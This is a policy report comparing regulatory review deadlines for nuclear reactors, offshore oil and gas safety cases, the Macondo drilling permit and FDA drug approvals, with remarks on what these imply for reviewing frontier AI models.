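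The company's probabilistic risk assessment, which estimates how often accidents would happen and how bad they would be, covered failures inside the plant but not earthquakes, fires, floods or high winds. The company listed seven research projects it still had to finish. One concerned what happens if the liquid sodium that carries heat from the reactor meets the molten salt that stores it. The heat exchanger that keeps the two apart was still at the conceptual stage.

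The staff attached six conditions to the permit, three of which concern this research. For example, the company must report every year on the sodium-salt work and must map the bedrock as it digs to check for fractures. It expects to finish construction by February 2031 at the latest, and the research before then.

Restricted previews of AI models follow a similar logic, since a developer can learn from a small group of users before releasing a model to everyone. But the gap between the two stages is much shorter. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol to the public 13 days after its preview, which left little time to act on anything it learned.

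### How the NRC saved time

Much of the work took place before the formal review began. X-energy, which designed the Long Mott reactor, had been talking to the NRC since 2018, according to World Nuclear News' *Texas SMR plant moves to final permitting stage* (2026). TVA's pre-application period for Clinch River lasted 38 months, from February 2022 to April 2025, and the review took 14 months, according to the NRC's *Clinch River Nuclear Site Application*. TerraPower sent the NRC technical reports and white papers, and the staff did a trial inspection of the draft application, called a readiness assessment, just before the company filed. Some of this work continued into the formal review, when the staff assessed 13 of TerraPower's technical reports alongside the application.

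Pre-application work lets a company hear objections early and file a better application. The official review period excludes this work, so a new type of reactor takes longer than 18 months to approve in a country with an 18-month review.

The staff credited the speed of the Kemmerer safety review to several changes in how they worked. A small core team ran the review throughout, and the staff wrote shorter findings. They relied heavily on audits, in which reviewers examine a company's files and question its engineers directly, instead of sending formal questions back and forth. The agency's lawyers read only the parts that the staff considered legally risky, and the staff marked other chapters as needing no legal review. Work on the evaluation continued through the government shutdown of October and November 2025.

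Environmental reviews have also become shorter. The environmental impact statement for Kemmerer was about a third of the usual length. For Long Mott, the NRC wrote an environmental assessment instead of a full statement, which is allowed when the agency finds no significant impact. *Long Mott Environmental Assessment Marks Progress Toward Modernized NRC Environmental Reviews* (2026), from the Breakthrough Institute, a think tank that favours nuclear power, attributes the shorter review to the plant's small footprint and its location on an existing industrial site. The NRC finished the assessment in May 2026, six weeks before its target date.

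The hearings are also shorter. A power reactor needs a hearing even if nobody objects, and nobody petitioned to intervene against Kemmerer. The staff's main testimony in that hearing was a written paper covering only what was new or unusual about the plant. The commissioners authorised the permit 11 weeks later.

AI has had a limited part in speeding up reviews. The NRC has introduced SimplifAI, a tool that helps staff find information and draft text in particular programmes, and it meets the industry's trade body every month about data for such tools. The Inspector General lists these among the agency's efforts but gives no figure for time saved, and the staff don't mention AI in explaining why the Kemmerer review went quickly. The NRC reached 18 months by using core teams and audits, though AI may matter more as the tools improve.

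### The charge that safety questions were deferred

Edwin Lyman directs nuclear power safety at the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group. In its *NRC's Rushed Approval of Bill Gates' Experimental Wyoming Nuclear Reactor* (2025), he argued that the NRC staff could have finished the Kemmerer review so early only by ignoring serious safety problems or leaving them to the operating licence stage, when it might be too late to fix them.

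Lyman's main example is containment. Conventional reactors in the United States sit inside a strong building meant to hold radioactive material if the core melts. TerraPower's Kemmerer plant has no such building and relies on a "functional containment", a series of barriers that includes the metal cladding around the fuel, the boundary of the cooling system and part of the reactor building. Lyman quoted the staff's admission that they had not finally determined whether this would perform adequately, because the design was still preliminary. He argued that if they later decide it won't, nobody could realistically add a containment building to a half-built plant.

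A year later, Lyman made the same objection to Long Mott. He wrote in *Approval of Construction of Four Containment-Free Reactors is Another Clear Sign* (2026) that the design depends almost entirely on its coated fuel particles to contain radioactive material during a severe accident, and that nobody has demonstrated that they can.

The staff responded on Kemmerer in front of the commissioners about two weeks after Lyman's statement. The reactor's cooling system runs at close to atmospheric pressure, so there is much less pressure to push radioactive material out than in a conventional reactor. The NRC had set out its approach to functional containment in 2018, long before the 18-month limit. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of independent experts that reviews reactor applications, supported the permit. The staff maintained that they had cut no corners on safety.

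The committee's letter supports Lyman's case more than the staff's summary suggests. The committee listed several matters for special attention at the operating stage, including the functional containment, the reactor's response to sudden increases in power, and sodium fires. Lyman raised all three in his statement. He and the committee largely agree about what remains unresolved but disagree about whether it can wait until the operating stage.

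The deadline is probably not the main reason that safety questions remain open. The original 27-month schedule would also have ended in a construction permit based on a preliminary design, and nine more months would not have finished research that the company expects to run until construction ends. The pace of the NRC's review doesn't change how long that research takes. This answers the charge that the staff rushed, but not Lyman's stronger point that some questions ought to be settled before construction starts. ONR sometimes puts a hold point before construction for the same reason. Refusal also becomes harder as the money is spent. Lyman's organisation puts the cost of Kemmerer at $10 billion, with up to $2 billion from the federal government, and if the NRC finds the containment inadequate in 2030, it will be under great pressure to find some way to approve it.

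Even so, the review shows signs of haste. TerraPower submitted a revised safety analysis on 3 October 2025 and replaced parts of two chapters on 19 November, three days after the advisory committee sent its letter. The replacements may have been minor, but a reviewer with more time would normally want the final text before the committee's outside experts gave their opinion.

### Staff numbers and independence

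The NRC is losing staff while it promises faster reviews. Between October 2025 and June 2026 it hired 72 people and lost 357, according to its status report. The net loss of 285 is more than a tenth of its roughly 2,450 full-time posts. Losses had slowed by the spring, when 55 people joined and 68 left. These totals don't show how many reactor reviewers left. Trump's order required the NRC to cut staff overall but allowed it to add staff for licensing new reactors.

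The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in *Priority Open Recommendations* (2026) that the NRC had carried out none of the nine priority recommendations it had received a year earlier. The recommendations aim partly to ensure that the agency has enough knowledgeable staff for licence reviews in the coming years. The advisory committee that examined Kemmerer is also shrinking under the order, which limits its personnel and functions to the minimum that the law requires.

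The White House also has more control over the NRC than it used to. A February 2025 order extended White House review of regulations to independent agencies, so the NRC must now submit its rules for review before issuing them. The review covers rules, not individual permits, and its defenders see it as ordinary accountability. In June 2025 Trump dismissed one of the five commissioners, Christopher Hanson. In the Union of Concerned Scientists' *New Executive Orders Undercut Nuclear Regulatory Commission Authority to Protect Public Safety* (2025), Lyman criticizes the May 2025 orders as an attack on the agency's independence.

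Eleven State Attorneys General (2026) filed comments on the July licensing proposal. In separate comments on environmental reviews, State Attorneys General objected that streamlining would make the analysis less robust, and noted that the NRC considers its existing process "more thorough" than the proposed one.

### Could the NRC have refused?

All three applicants in 2026 received their permits, and the NRC's announcements gave little sense that it might have refused any of them. The NRC did deny an application in January 2022 from Oklo, another reactor developer, because the company had not supplied enough information about accidents and safety systems. That was before the present milestones, and the NRC has not issued a comparable refusal under them.

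The Kemmerer review did change the plant, however. Because of the staff's questions about earthquakes, the company revised how it classifies and protects some equipment, including pipes that carry sodium. After further digging during the review, it also agreed to move a utility corridor and alter a car park to avoid two archaeological sites. These changes were modest, but a review that was only a formality would not have produced them.

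The reviewers also used audits to see material outside the company's application, and they drew on the operating history of earlier sodium-cooled reactors, particularly an American experimental one. But no opponent took part in the Kemmerer hearing, and the lawyers read only some of the chapters.

The NRC can still take longer than scheduled, since it only has to report a late evaluation. A binding deadline would change that, depending on how the rule treats incomplete applications. If the NRC could neither pause the deadline nor refuse an application without political trouble, it would be tempted to approve the plant with more conditions and leave more issues to the operating licence review.

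Staffing is the NRC's weakest point. The Clinch River review needed surprisingly few hours, so a smaller agency can perhaps handle a few reactors. But that reactor was a familiar type on a site the NRC had already examined, and the queue is growing. All three permits appear to have been properly reviewed. Reviewing the operating licences as carefully will be harder, because by then the agency may have fewer experienced reviewers and the companies will have spent most of the money.

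### Britain's generic design assessment

Britain has no 18-month limit for new reactors. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) and the environmental regulators examine a design through a generic design assessment, usually before anyone has settled where to build it. The process is voluntary and has no statutory deadline, although the regulators and the company agree a timetable. If the design passes, ONR issues a design acceptance confirmation and the Environment Agency issues a statement of design acceptability. To build the reactor, a company still needs a site licence and ONR's consent.

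The UK HPR1000 is a Chinese design that the state-owned company CGN and the French company EDF wanted to build at Bradwell in Essex. It went through an older, four-step version of the process. After a preparatory step that began in January 2017, the regulators examined the claims in the safety case from November 2017, the arguments from November 2018 and the evidence from February 2020. They approved the design in February 2022, after 61 months. The evidence step alone took two years, longer than the NRC's entire milestone. No one has begun building the reactor in Britain.

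The current process has three steps. First, the regulators and the company agree the scope and timetable. The regulators then assess the fundamentals of the design to find anything that might prevent its approval, and finally they assess the evidence in detail. Rolls-Royce SMR, which is developing a small pressurised-water reactor, started the process in April 2022, moved to the second step in April 2023 and reached the third in July 2024. The third step was due to end in August 2026, but the regulators and the company later moved the date to December. The whole process would then take 56 months, only five fewer than for the HPR1000.

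Even a design assessment of nearly five years doesn't remove political pressure. The British government selected the Rolls-Royce design for the country's first small reactors in June 2025, about 18 months before the assessment was due to finish. Long reviews can also defer some matters, which ONR records as "assessment findings" that the future operator must resolve.

A regulator with no deadline can more easily withhold approval without refusing it. ONR finished its planned assessment of the AP1000, the design built at Vogtle, in December 2011 with 51 issues still open, so it gave Westinghouse only an interim confirmation. The company stopped work on the assessment until it had a British project in prospect, then resolved the issues and received full approval in March 2017. Under a binding 18-month limit, ONR would have had to refuse the design or accept it with the 51 issues unresolved.

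## Offshore safety cases in Australia and Britain, and US drilling permits

Offshore oil and gas regulators decide much faster than nuclear ones. NOPSEMA, the Australian regulator, must respond to a new safety case within 90 days of receiving it, and its British counterpart plans to decide on a new production platform within 180 days. In the United States in April 2010, an official approved a late change to BP's Macondo well in less than 90 minutes, and the well blew out four days later. The difference between quick reviews and superficial ones has been studied more closely in offshore oil and gas than in most industries.

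Offshore operators need a safety case because of Piper Alpha, a platform in the British North Sea that exploded and burned on 6 July 1988, killing 167 people. A maintenance crew had removed a safety valve from a pump, and the night shift, unaware of this, started the pump. Lord Cullen, the judge who led the public inquiry, reported in 1990. He recommended that every operator submit a safety case showing the regulator that it had identified the major hazards on its installation and had them under control. He also recommended that the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) take over offshore safety from the Department of Energy, which had an interest in oil production. Britain acted on both recommendations in the early 1990s, and Australia adopted a similar system soon afterwards.

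### Australia's 90 and 30 days

The Australian Government's *Offshore Petroleum and Greenhouse Gas Storage (Safety) Regulations 2024* make it an offence to carry out work at an offshore facility without an accepted safety case that covers it. NOPSEMA has 90 days from receipt to assess a new safety case and 30 days to assess a revised one. Most of its work is on revisions. An operator must revise the case if it wants to modify or dismantle the facility in a way the case doesn't cover, the risk to workers has risen significantly, or it loses a control that the case identifies as critical to safety. It must also submit a revision every five years.

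NOPSEMA can accept a safety case in full, accept it for only some stages of the facility's life, accept it with conditions, reject it or propose a new timetable. In practice it avoids conditions unless its chief executive agrees that the circumstances are exceptional, because it regards a safety case that needs them as probably not good enough. The NRC, by contrast, attached six conditions to the construction permit for the Kemmerer reactor.

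The regulations put no limit on the length of the new timetable, and a late decision is still valid. Environment plans, which NOPSEMA assesses under separate rules, give a clearer idea of how long such an extension can last. In May 2019 NOPSEMA was unable to decide within 30 days on the plan for Stromlo-1, an exploration well, because of the plan's complexity, according to a headline on Energy News Bulletin's *NOPSEMA* page. In March 2025 a headline on the site's page for the regulator's chief executive, *Sue McCarrey*, reported that the plan for the Stag oil project had won approval 834 days after the company lodged it. These are extreme examples because environment plans attract more public opposition than safety cases do, but the safety regulations would permit equally long delays.

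Requests for information can also lengthen a review. NOPSEMA may make two requests on a new safety case but only one on a revised one, and must allow the operator at least ten days to reply. If the operator misses the deadline, NOPSEMA will generally decide using the information it already has. These requests don't stop the clock, so a review can run past its time limit only if NOPSEMA gives notice that it cannot decide by then.

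An operator whose new safety case fails its first assessment could wait 360 days for a final decision, even without extensions: 90 days for the first assessment, up to 180 to amend the case and 90 for the second assessment. If the amended case still falls short, NOPSEMA must reject it, but the operator can submit a new one.

If NOPSEMA rejects a revision, the old safety case stays in force and the platform can keep operating without the change. This harms the operator less than having a new case rejected, and it makes the 30-day reviews much less pressured. NOPSEMA will not assess two revisions from the same operator at once. If an operator submits a second revision before hearing about the first, NOPSEMA sends a notice that it cannot decide yet.

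### Work that happens before the clock starts

Some of the slowest work takes place outside the 90 days. After the operator and NOPSEMA agree on the scope of validation, the validator must check the design, construction and installation, and NOPSEMA can't accept the safety case until it has a satisfactory result. NOPSEMA will ordinarily reject the case if the validation is still missing 60 days after it finishes its own assessment. It warns that a design new to Australian waters may need very early discussion.

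The other early step is a design notification, which anyone planning a new production facility has had to submit since 12 June 2025, according to NOPSEMA's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2025). The Australian Government (2024) introduced the scheme to involve NOPSEMA in design questions earlier. The notification must describe the chosen design, the alternatives considered and how the company chose between them. The company must submit it before construction begins and early enough for NOPSEMA's comments to affect the final design. NOPSEMA suggests submitting it once the company has picked a concept but before it has done much detailed engineering.

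Without this step, NOPSEMA might first see a design when it was too late to change it. The ban on working without a safety case applies only at the offshore site, so a company can build a floating production vessel in a shipyard and sail it to Australia before it needs an accepted case to begin installing it. By then a serious design fault would be extremely expensive to fix. An AI developer is in much the same position when it brings a finished model to a regulator just before release.

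The company's later safety case must by law list each matter that NOPSEMA raised about the design and explain how the company changed the design or why it did not. NOPSEMA may accept the case only if it is satisfied that the design deals with its comments adequately.

### What the Australian figures show

NOPSEMA's tables show whether it answered in time, but not how many days its assessments took.

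| | New safety cases, 2025 | Revised safety cases, 2025 | Revised safety cases, Jan–Mar 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First written notice given | 15 | 99 | 22 |
| First notice on time | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Assessments completed | 14 | 99 | 14 |
| Accepted, of those completed | 86% | 82% | 86% |

The 2025 figures come from NOPSEMA's *Quarterly Tables 2025* and the later ones from its *Quarterly Data Tables* (2026). NOPSEMA also accepted both new safety cases it finished assessing in early 2026.

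The perfect record measures only the time to NOPSEMA's first formal notice, which can be a final decision or a notice that it can't decide yet. In the third quarter of 2025, NOPSEMA gave first notices on 43 safety cases and completed only 22 assessments. At least 21 of the 43 cases therefore received an on-time notice but no final decision that quarter. Some operators may have withdrawn their submissions, but most were probably still waiting for a decision. In the next quarter, NOPSEMA gave 16 first notices and completed 31 assessments.

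NOPSEMA has also revised some of its results. *Quarterly Data Tables* (2025) first listed 25 of 26 revised cases (96%) as on time in early 2025. The version published in February 2026 gives 100% for the same 26 cases. An annual table from the same day counts 94 revisions for 2025, five fewer than the quarterly table. The differences are small, and NOPSEMA warns that its data may change.

NOPSEMA's record for all important permission documents is slightly worse than its record for safety cases. In the year to June 2025, it gave notice on 203 such documents, 97% of them within the legal time limit, according to its *Annual Report 2024-25* (2025). It attributed the late notices, about six, to extenuating circumstances that it had discussed with the companies.

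The acceptance rates are more informative than the on-time rates. In 2025, NOPSEMA turned down two of the 14 new safety cases it finished assessing and about 18 of the 99 revisions. About one in six completed assessments ended in something other than acceptance, a much higher rate than the NRC's for construction permits in 2026. The tables don't show how many of the operators NOPSEMA turned down later succeeded with a better version.

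The workload is steady from year to year but uneven within each year. Operators submitted between 68 and 109 new and revised safety cases a year from 2016 to 2025, according to NOPSEMA's *Annual Tables 2025*. In 2024, they submitted 16 in the first quarter and 37 in the last. NOPSEMA still gave nearly all its first notices on time in the next quarter. A regulator of AI models could cope with peaks more easily if it had NOPSEMA's freedom to announce a new timetable.

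### Britain's day-by-day procedure

In Britain, safety cases are assessed by the Offshore Major Accident Regulator, a partnership between HSE and the government's offshore environmental regulator. HSE's *Framework Diagram* (2021) sets out a numbered timetable for its staff, which varies in length by type of submission. Non-production installations are mainly mobile drilling rigs and accommodation units. A material change is a significant alteration to an installation that already has an accepted case.

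| Step | Mobile and other non-production installations | Production installations | Material changes and dismantling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator submits the case | Day 0 | Day 0 | Day 0 |
| Managers take on their roles | Day 1 | Day 1 | Day 1 |
| Initial review, and instructions to assessors | Days 2–15 | Days 2–15 | Days 2–15 |
| Assessors agree their instructions | Days 16–30 | Days 16–30 | Days 16–30 |
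| Assessors begin their written assessments | Days 16–40 | Days 16–85 | Days 16–40 |
| Operator answers issues and questions | Days 17–59 | Days 17–104 | Days 17–59 |
| Stocktake of progress | Days 40–66 | Days 85–120 | Days 40–66 |
| Assessors finish | By day 80 | By day 170 | By day 80 |
| Recommendation to the decision maker | Days 81–85 | Days 171–175 | Days 81–85 |
| Decision | Days 86–90 | Days 176–180 | Days 86–90 |

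The initial review does more than NOPSEMA's completeness check. If a case has little prospect of acceptance, the case manager sends it back within about two weeks, before the specialists have spent time on it. For other cases, the assessment manager writes instructions that set the scope of each specialist's review. Specialists must keep to that scope and need not re-examine information the regulator has already accepted. Restricting the scope saves time, but a specialist who notices something worrying outside it would have to persuade a manager to widen it.

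When an assessor finds a problem, they record it as an "assessment issue", and the operator must respond formally. At the stocktake, the assessment manager compares progress with the timetable and considers whether to extend it. The case manager and the operator must both agree to any extension. After the stocktake window closes, the assessors have 50 days to finish a production case but only 14 to finish the others, so a late answer on a mobile rig leaves them little time. Finally, after the decision, the operator revises the safety case to include its answers.

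The day numbers in the regulator's internal timetable are performance targets, not statutory deadlines. They are designed to fit the notice periods in British law, with 180 days for six months and 90 for three. Under the 2015 safety case regulations, an operator must normally submit the case for a production installation at least six months before it starts operating, and the case for a mobile rig at least three months before the rig enters British waters. Material changes and dismantling also need three months' notice. The regulator can agree to a shorter period, but nobody may go ahead until it has accepted the case.

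British operators have no legal date by which they can demand an answer from the regulator, while Australian operators get a notice and a timetable by a fixed day. Britain allows twice as long as Australia to review the safety case for a production platform, and three times as long for a material change. This comparison exaggerates the gap, since some Australian reviews continue after the first notice and NOPSEMA, the Australian regulator, now comments on production designs beforehand. British operators must also notify their regulator of new production designs.

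### The Macondo permit

In 2010 the US agency in charge, the Minerals Management Service (MMS), checked drilling plans against detailed rules and issued permits, rather than requiring a safety case. A company that changed its plans had to apply to modify its permit.

By mid-April BP had nearly finished drilling the Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico and was preparing to seal it so that the Deepwater Horizon rig could leave and another could come later to produce the oil. MMS rules normally required a cement plug no more than 1,000 feet below the sea floor. On 16 April BP asked to set the plug about 3,300 feet below it. The deeper plug meant replacing more of the drilling mud in the well with seawater, which is lighter and holds back less pressure.

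MMS could approve an alternative procedure only if it was at least as safe as the normal one. President Obama's National Commission on the disaster reported in January 2011 that an MMS official had approved BP's request in less than 90 minutes. He had spoken to BP and accepted its reason for the depth, which was to protect a piece of equipment at the wellhead. The Commission could not tell what steps, if any, he had taken to check that the procedure was as safe as the usual one. On 20 April 2010 the well blew out, killing 11 people and starting an oil spill that lasted for months.

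Press accounts in 2010 also described MMS approving changes to the well's steel casing within minutes. The plug approval is a better example for judging the agency, because the Commission reconstructed what the official did and which rule he was supposed to apply.

The permit was not the only cause of the blowout. The cement at the bottom of the well failed, and the crew misread a pressure test that should have revealed it. MMS had no rule requiring that test, so more time spent on the application would not necessarily have caught the error. An untrained official might well have approved the plug even with a month to consider it. The Commission criticised the review as cursory but blamed the agency's narrow regulations and poor training more than the speed. It traced these failings to years of resistance from industry and too little support from Congress and successive governments.

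The Interior Department separated the collection of oil revenue from safety enforcement, and by October 2011 it had split the work of MMS among three bodies. New drilling rules in 2010 required operators to have an engineer certify the casing and cement design, carry out the pressure test, and get approval before replacing heavy drilling mud with seawater. The department also began requiring operators to run a safety management programme and have it audited.

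Unlike a safety case, the safety management programme did not need the regulator's acceptance before operators started work. The Commission wanted to go further, with an approach similar to the North Sea safety case for each facility. It also recommended that Congress give officials more than the 30 days the law allowed for reviewing an exploration plan, an earlier stage of permission.

### Applying the four questions

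Applications do get refused or changed in Australia, as the acceptance rates show. Britain's procedure gives assessors a formal way to demand changes, though the timetable doesn't show how often they use it. At Macondo, the official approved the plug as BP had proposed it. Australia's safety case doesn't cover the detailed management of wells, for which companies submit a separate plan. In 2025 NOPSEMA accepted all 33 of the revised well plans it finished assessing. That figure deserves some suspicion. It may mean that companies ask for sensible changes, but these plans are the closest Australian equivalent to the Macondo application, and NOPSEMA almost never refuses them.

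NOPSEMA sees evidence that the applicant did not select, partly through its own inspections, of which it carried out 151 in the year to June 2025. The validation adds a technical opinion from someone who must show competence and access to the data, although the operator arranges it. The MMS official, by contrast, seems to have relied largely on a conversation with BP.

If NOPSEMA, the Australian regulator, runs out of time to review a safety case, it can reject the case or set a new timetable. In Britain an extension needs the operator's consent, but the operator has every reason to agree because it can't start work without acceptance. The US official who reviewed BP's permit applications for the Macondo well was not facing the end of a review period. But BP had an incentive to hurry because the rig cost it about a million dollars a day, and a regulator can feel that pressure even without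 a legal deadline.

NOPSEMA spent A$53 million in the year to June 2025, 82% of it on staff. Most of its income came from industry fees and levies, so its income falls when companies submit fewer documents. The government gave it A$20 million that year to cover a forecast shortfall, but NOPSEMA had not needed to spend the money by the end of June. MMS lacked enough trained people and, in the Commission's view, the political support to get them.

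On these answers, the Australian and British reviews aren't rubber stamps, and the plug approval was. But one provision in the Australian regulations could lead to another Macondo. NOPSEMA may consent to an activity that departs from the accepted safety case if it is satisfied that there will be no significant new risk. The regulations set no minimum time for that judgement, and the wording is not much stricter than the American test that the MMS official was supposed to apply. Australia's advantage is that its official can compare the request with an existing analysis of the facility's major hazards, so the protection depends on the quality of that analysis and on someone reading it.

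### Why 90 days can be enough

Offshore reviews can be short partly because the hazards are familiar. Every safety case must address blowouts, fires, explosions and how everyone on board would escape, and the regulations list the subjects it must cover. The assessors have seen dozens of earlier cases, and even an unusual new platform rarely brings a type of accident risk that nobody has considered.

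The operator also does its analysis before the regulator's review begins. It must identify every hazard that could cause a major accident, assess the likelihood and consequences of each, and show that its controls reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable. It must consult its workforce as well. Preparing this evidence can take far longer than 90 days, and the regulator samples the work instead of repeating it.

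NOPSEMA examines only a sample of topics closely, so it can miss errors in the others. Its 90-day review of documents also can't show whether people will follow the safety case after it is accepted. Inspections have to catch these problems. Operators reported 209 failures of safety-critical controls in 2025. In NOPSEMA's *Australia's Offshore Energy Industry Performance Report 2025*, the chief executive, Sue McCarrey, blamed serious incidents on weak systems, leadership and safety culture more often than on a single technical fault.

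A regulator of frontier models could copy the timetable more easily than the conditions that make it possible. There is no comparable list of the ways an advanced model could cause a disaster, and developers' methods for measuring the risks are much less mature. The regulator would therefore have to do a good deal of original research during a 90-day review, and reviewing only a sample of topics would be risky because reviewers would not know which ones mattered most.

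The 30-day review of revisions is the more promising part of the offshore system. A developer could submit a full safety case for its first model, then a revision for each successor explaining what had changed and why the earlier argument still held. A 30-day review would fit between main releases at OpenAI and Anthropic. The number of submissions would also be manageable, since OpenAI, Anthropic and Google together release about 30 models of all sizes a year, while NOPSEMA receives around 100 safety cases.

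The weak point is deciding when a successor is similar enough to count as a revision. In Australia the operator must judge whether a change is significant, though it can ask the regulator, NOPSEMA, which can demand a revision if it disagrees. A platform with a new compressor is still largely the same platform, but a new AI model may have capabilities that its predecessor lacked, and the developer may discover them only after submitting the safety case.

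## The FDA's standard review clock for new drugs

The FDA now typically approves a new drug 12 months after receiving the application, or eight months if it has given the drug priority. In 1991 the average review took 33 months. Researchers have compared drugs the FDA approved close to its target dates with other approved drugs, so there is more evidence about how deadlines affect decisions on drugs than on reactors or oil platforms.

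### How the clock came about

Under a 1938 act, a company could start selling a new drug in the United States 60 days after filing an application unless the FDA objected. The sedative thalidomide nearly reached the American market this way, but FDA reviewer Frances Kelsey found the application incomplete each time the 60 days were running out, which restarted the clock. After the drug caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies abroad, Congress changed the law in 1962 to require FDA approval of each new drug.

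The statute now gives the FDA 180 days after filing to approve an application or offer the company a hearing on refusing it, unless both agree to more time. A drug can't go on sale just because the 180 days run out, and the FDA used to exceed them routinely. The 33-month average comes from KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*, which put the figure for 2001 at 19 months. *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2011) describes the FDA as having no time constraint in the two decades before 1992. It defines a deadline as a target time with a penalty for missing it, and the 180-day limit had no real penalty.

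Congress introduced the FDA's review clock in 1992 with the Prescription Drug User Fee Act (PDUFA), which let the agency collect fees from drug companies in exchange for committing to performance goals, according to a history by the American Action Forum, a think tank. Because Congress must renew the fees every five years, the FDA risks losing the money if its reviews are slow. In fiscal 2025, which ended in September 2025, the fee for an application with clinical data was $4.3 million. About half of the FDA's budget came from its various user fees, according to RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists.

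The first goals were 12 months for a standard drug and six months for a priority drug, meaning one that treats a condition with no satisfactory therapy or significantly improves on existing products. The 1997 renewal cut the standard goal to ten months (*Prescription for Error?*, Harvard Magazine, 2008). The 2012 renewal kept the ten-month goal but, for most novel drugs, started the count after the 60-day filing check, so the wait for a standard decision went back to about 12 months from submission.

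The current goals expire with the fees in September 2027. On 14 August 2026 the FDA published proposed goals for the following five years, with comments due by 16 October, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Releases Proposed PDUFA VIII Commitment Letter* (2026). The proposal would keep the existing review timelines, according to *What's New in PDUFA VIII* (2026) by BIO, the biotechnology industry's trade group. Congress still has to pass the renewal.

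### The goals and what they cover

The FDA has separate goals for new drugs, resubmissions and changes to drugs already on the market. Its *Performance Report to Congress* for fiscal 2025 gives final results for applications from fiscal 2024.

| Type of application | Goal | Decided on time, fiscal 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Novel drug, priority | 6 months after filing check | 38 of 40 |
| Novel drug, standard | 10 months after filing check | 27 of 29 |
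| Drug with a known active ingredient, priority | 6 months after receipt | 9 of 9 |
| Drug with a known active ingredient, standard | 10 months after receipt | 46 of 47 |
| Resubmission after a refusal | 2 or 6 months | 51 of 53 |
| New use or other efficacy change to an approved drug | 6 or 10 months | 283 of 297 |
| Manufacturing change | 4 or 6 months | 3,122 of 3,207 |

Novel drugs here include biological products, such as antibodies. Four novel drugs were still under standard review and within their goal dates at the end of September 2025. The FDA's faster routes, including breakthrough status, priority vouchers and emergency authorisation, change the timetable or the evidence required for selected products.

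Manufacturing changes make up almost nine-tenths of this workload. A company must wait for approval before making some changes, and the FDA aims to decide those within four months. It takes up to six months to review the others, which the company may introduce without prior approval. This division would be useful for AI models, where a regulator could require approval before release for major changes and check minor ones afterwards. As with Australian safety case revisions, it would depend on the company classifying each change correctly.

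### What happens at the goal date

The figures leave out applications that the FDA refuses to file and those that companies withdraw within 60 days. A later withdrawal counts towards the goal if it happens in time, as an approval or a refusal does.

The FDA reports missed goals to Congress each year, along with a corrective action report, but missing a goal doesn't allow the drug to go on sale. The FDA also has less reason to hurry once it misses the deadline, because a late application can no longer count towards its 90% target. Carpenter and colleagues found that approvals fell sharply after the deadline, so a company can't assume that a late decision will come soon.

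The FDA can extend a review by three months for a major amendment, and a decision by the extended date still counts as on time. The median time to approve a standard drug rose to 15 months for fiscal 2023, the sum of the two-month check, the ten-month goal and a full extension. The FDA attributed the rise partly to extensions and partly to a higher share of novel drugs that year.

When the FDA turns down an application, it sends the company a complete response letter. Companies often resubmit. The FDA received 53 resubmissions in fiscal 2024, compared with 129 original applications. For a standard novel drug, a second cycle can double the wait from 12 months to two years if the company takes six months to fix the problems and the second review takes another six.

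### Recent performance

The FDA met all ten of its review goals for fiscal 2024 applications. At the end of September 2025, it was meeting eight of the ten for fiscal 2025 applications and could no longer meet the other two, even if every remaining decision was on time. Each of the two shortfalls came from one late decision in a category with only eight applications.

The median time from receipt to approval was 8 months for priority drugs and 12 months for standard ones. Both figures are estimates, and they include the time companies spent on their responses when a drug needed more than one review cycle. They match the filing check plus the review goal, so the FDA's reviews tend to take as long as the goals allow. A shorter goal would probably produce faster decisions, as the 1997 change did.

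Among fiscal 2024 applications, the FDA approved 76% of priority drugs and 68% of standard drugs in the first review cycle. The standard figure was 56% for fiscal 2023 and 50% for fiscal 2020. The FDA's wording leaves some doubt about whether these are percentages of all applications or only of those it eventually approved. If they cover only approved applications, the chance of first-cycle approval is lower than the figures suggest. Either way, the FDA turns down enough applications in the first cycle that its review is not a formality.

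The FDA's two centres that review drugs and biological products lost 940 people and gained ten between July and September 2025, according to *FDA Drug Reviews Held Steady in 2025 Despite Historic Staffing Losses*, published in The FDA Group's consultancy newsletter. In the same quarter the FDA missed 11% of its goal dates, up from an average of 4%, according to an analysis by the investment bank RBC, cited in Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA drug delays rise in Q3*. Refusals rose to 15% of decisions. *It's About Time* (Silverman and Pham, 2026) reports that the FDA still met nearly all its goals for novel products over the whole of 2025. The bad quarter may have been an exception, or the effects of the staff losses may take longer to appear.

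### Years of trials before the review

Clinical trials take much longer than the review. They typically last five to ten years and involve thousands of patients, according to *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2020). The paper cites an older estimate that about 90% of the drugs that enter human trials never win approval, so most of the selection happens before the FDA's ten-month clock starts. A 12-month review adds 10% to 20% to the time a company has already spent on trials, and priority status shortens the review by only four months.

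The FDA is involved during the trials too. Before a company first tests a drug in people, it must send the FDA its plan and wait 30 days. It may then begin unless the agency has put the study on hold. This approval by default covers a small trial, not sale to the public. The FDA also aims to answer within 30 days when a company responds to a hold, and within 45 days when a company asks it to assess a trial's design.

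When FDA reviewers open a drug application, which can run to 100,000 pages, they have results from experiments that the agency had a chance to influence. AI developers release models soon after training them and have much less evidence to submit, so copying the FDA's clock for AI would require either a faster way to produce good evidence or a much longer wait.

### Drugs approved just before the deadline

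A study of the deadlines by Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn, all at Harvard, appeared in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in March 2008. It used the approval times of all new active ingredients that the FDA reviewed between 1950 and 2004 to see whether the timing of approvals had changed after 1992. It also compared drugs approved in the two months before a deadline with drugs approved at other times. Serious safety problems, mainly withdrawals and new black-box warnings (the FDA's most prominent label warning), later occurred with 14% of the near-deadline drugs and 3% of the others.

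The FDA could not reproduce the numbers. Douglas Throckmorton, a deputy director of its drug centre, also said that the agency approves the vast majority of new drugs at or just before the goal date, according to Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed*. If so, the near-deadline group should have been much larger than the comparison group, but it was smaller. Part of the difference may come from how the two sides define the goal date. In their 2011 study, Carpenter and colleagues counted months from the first submission, so a drug approved on the last day of an extended or second review would not have counted as near-deadline.

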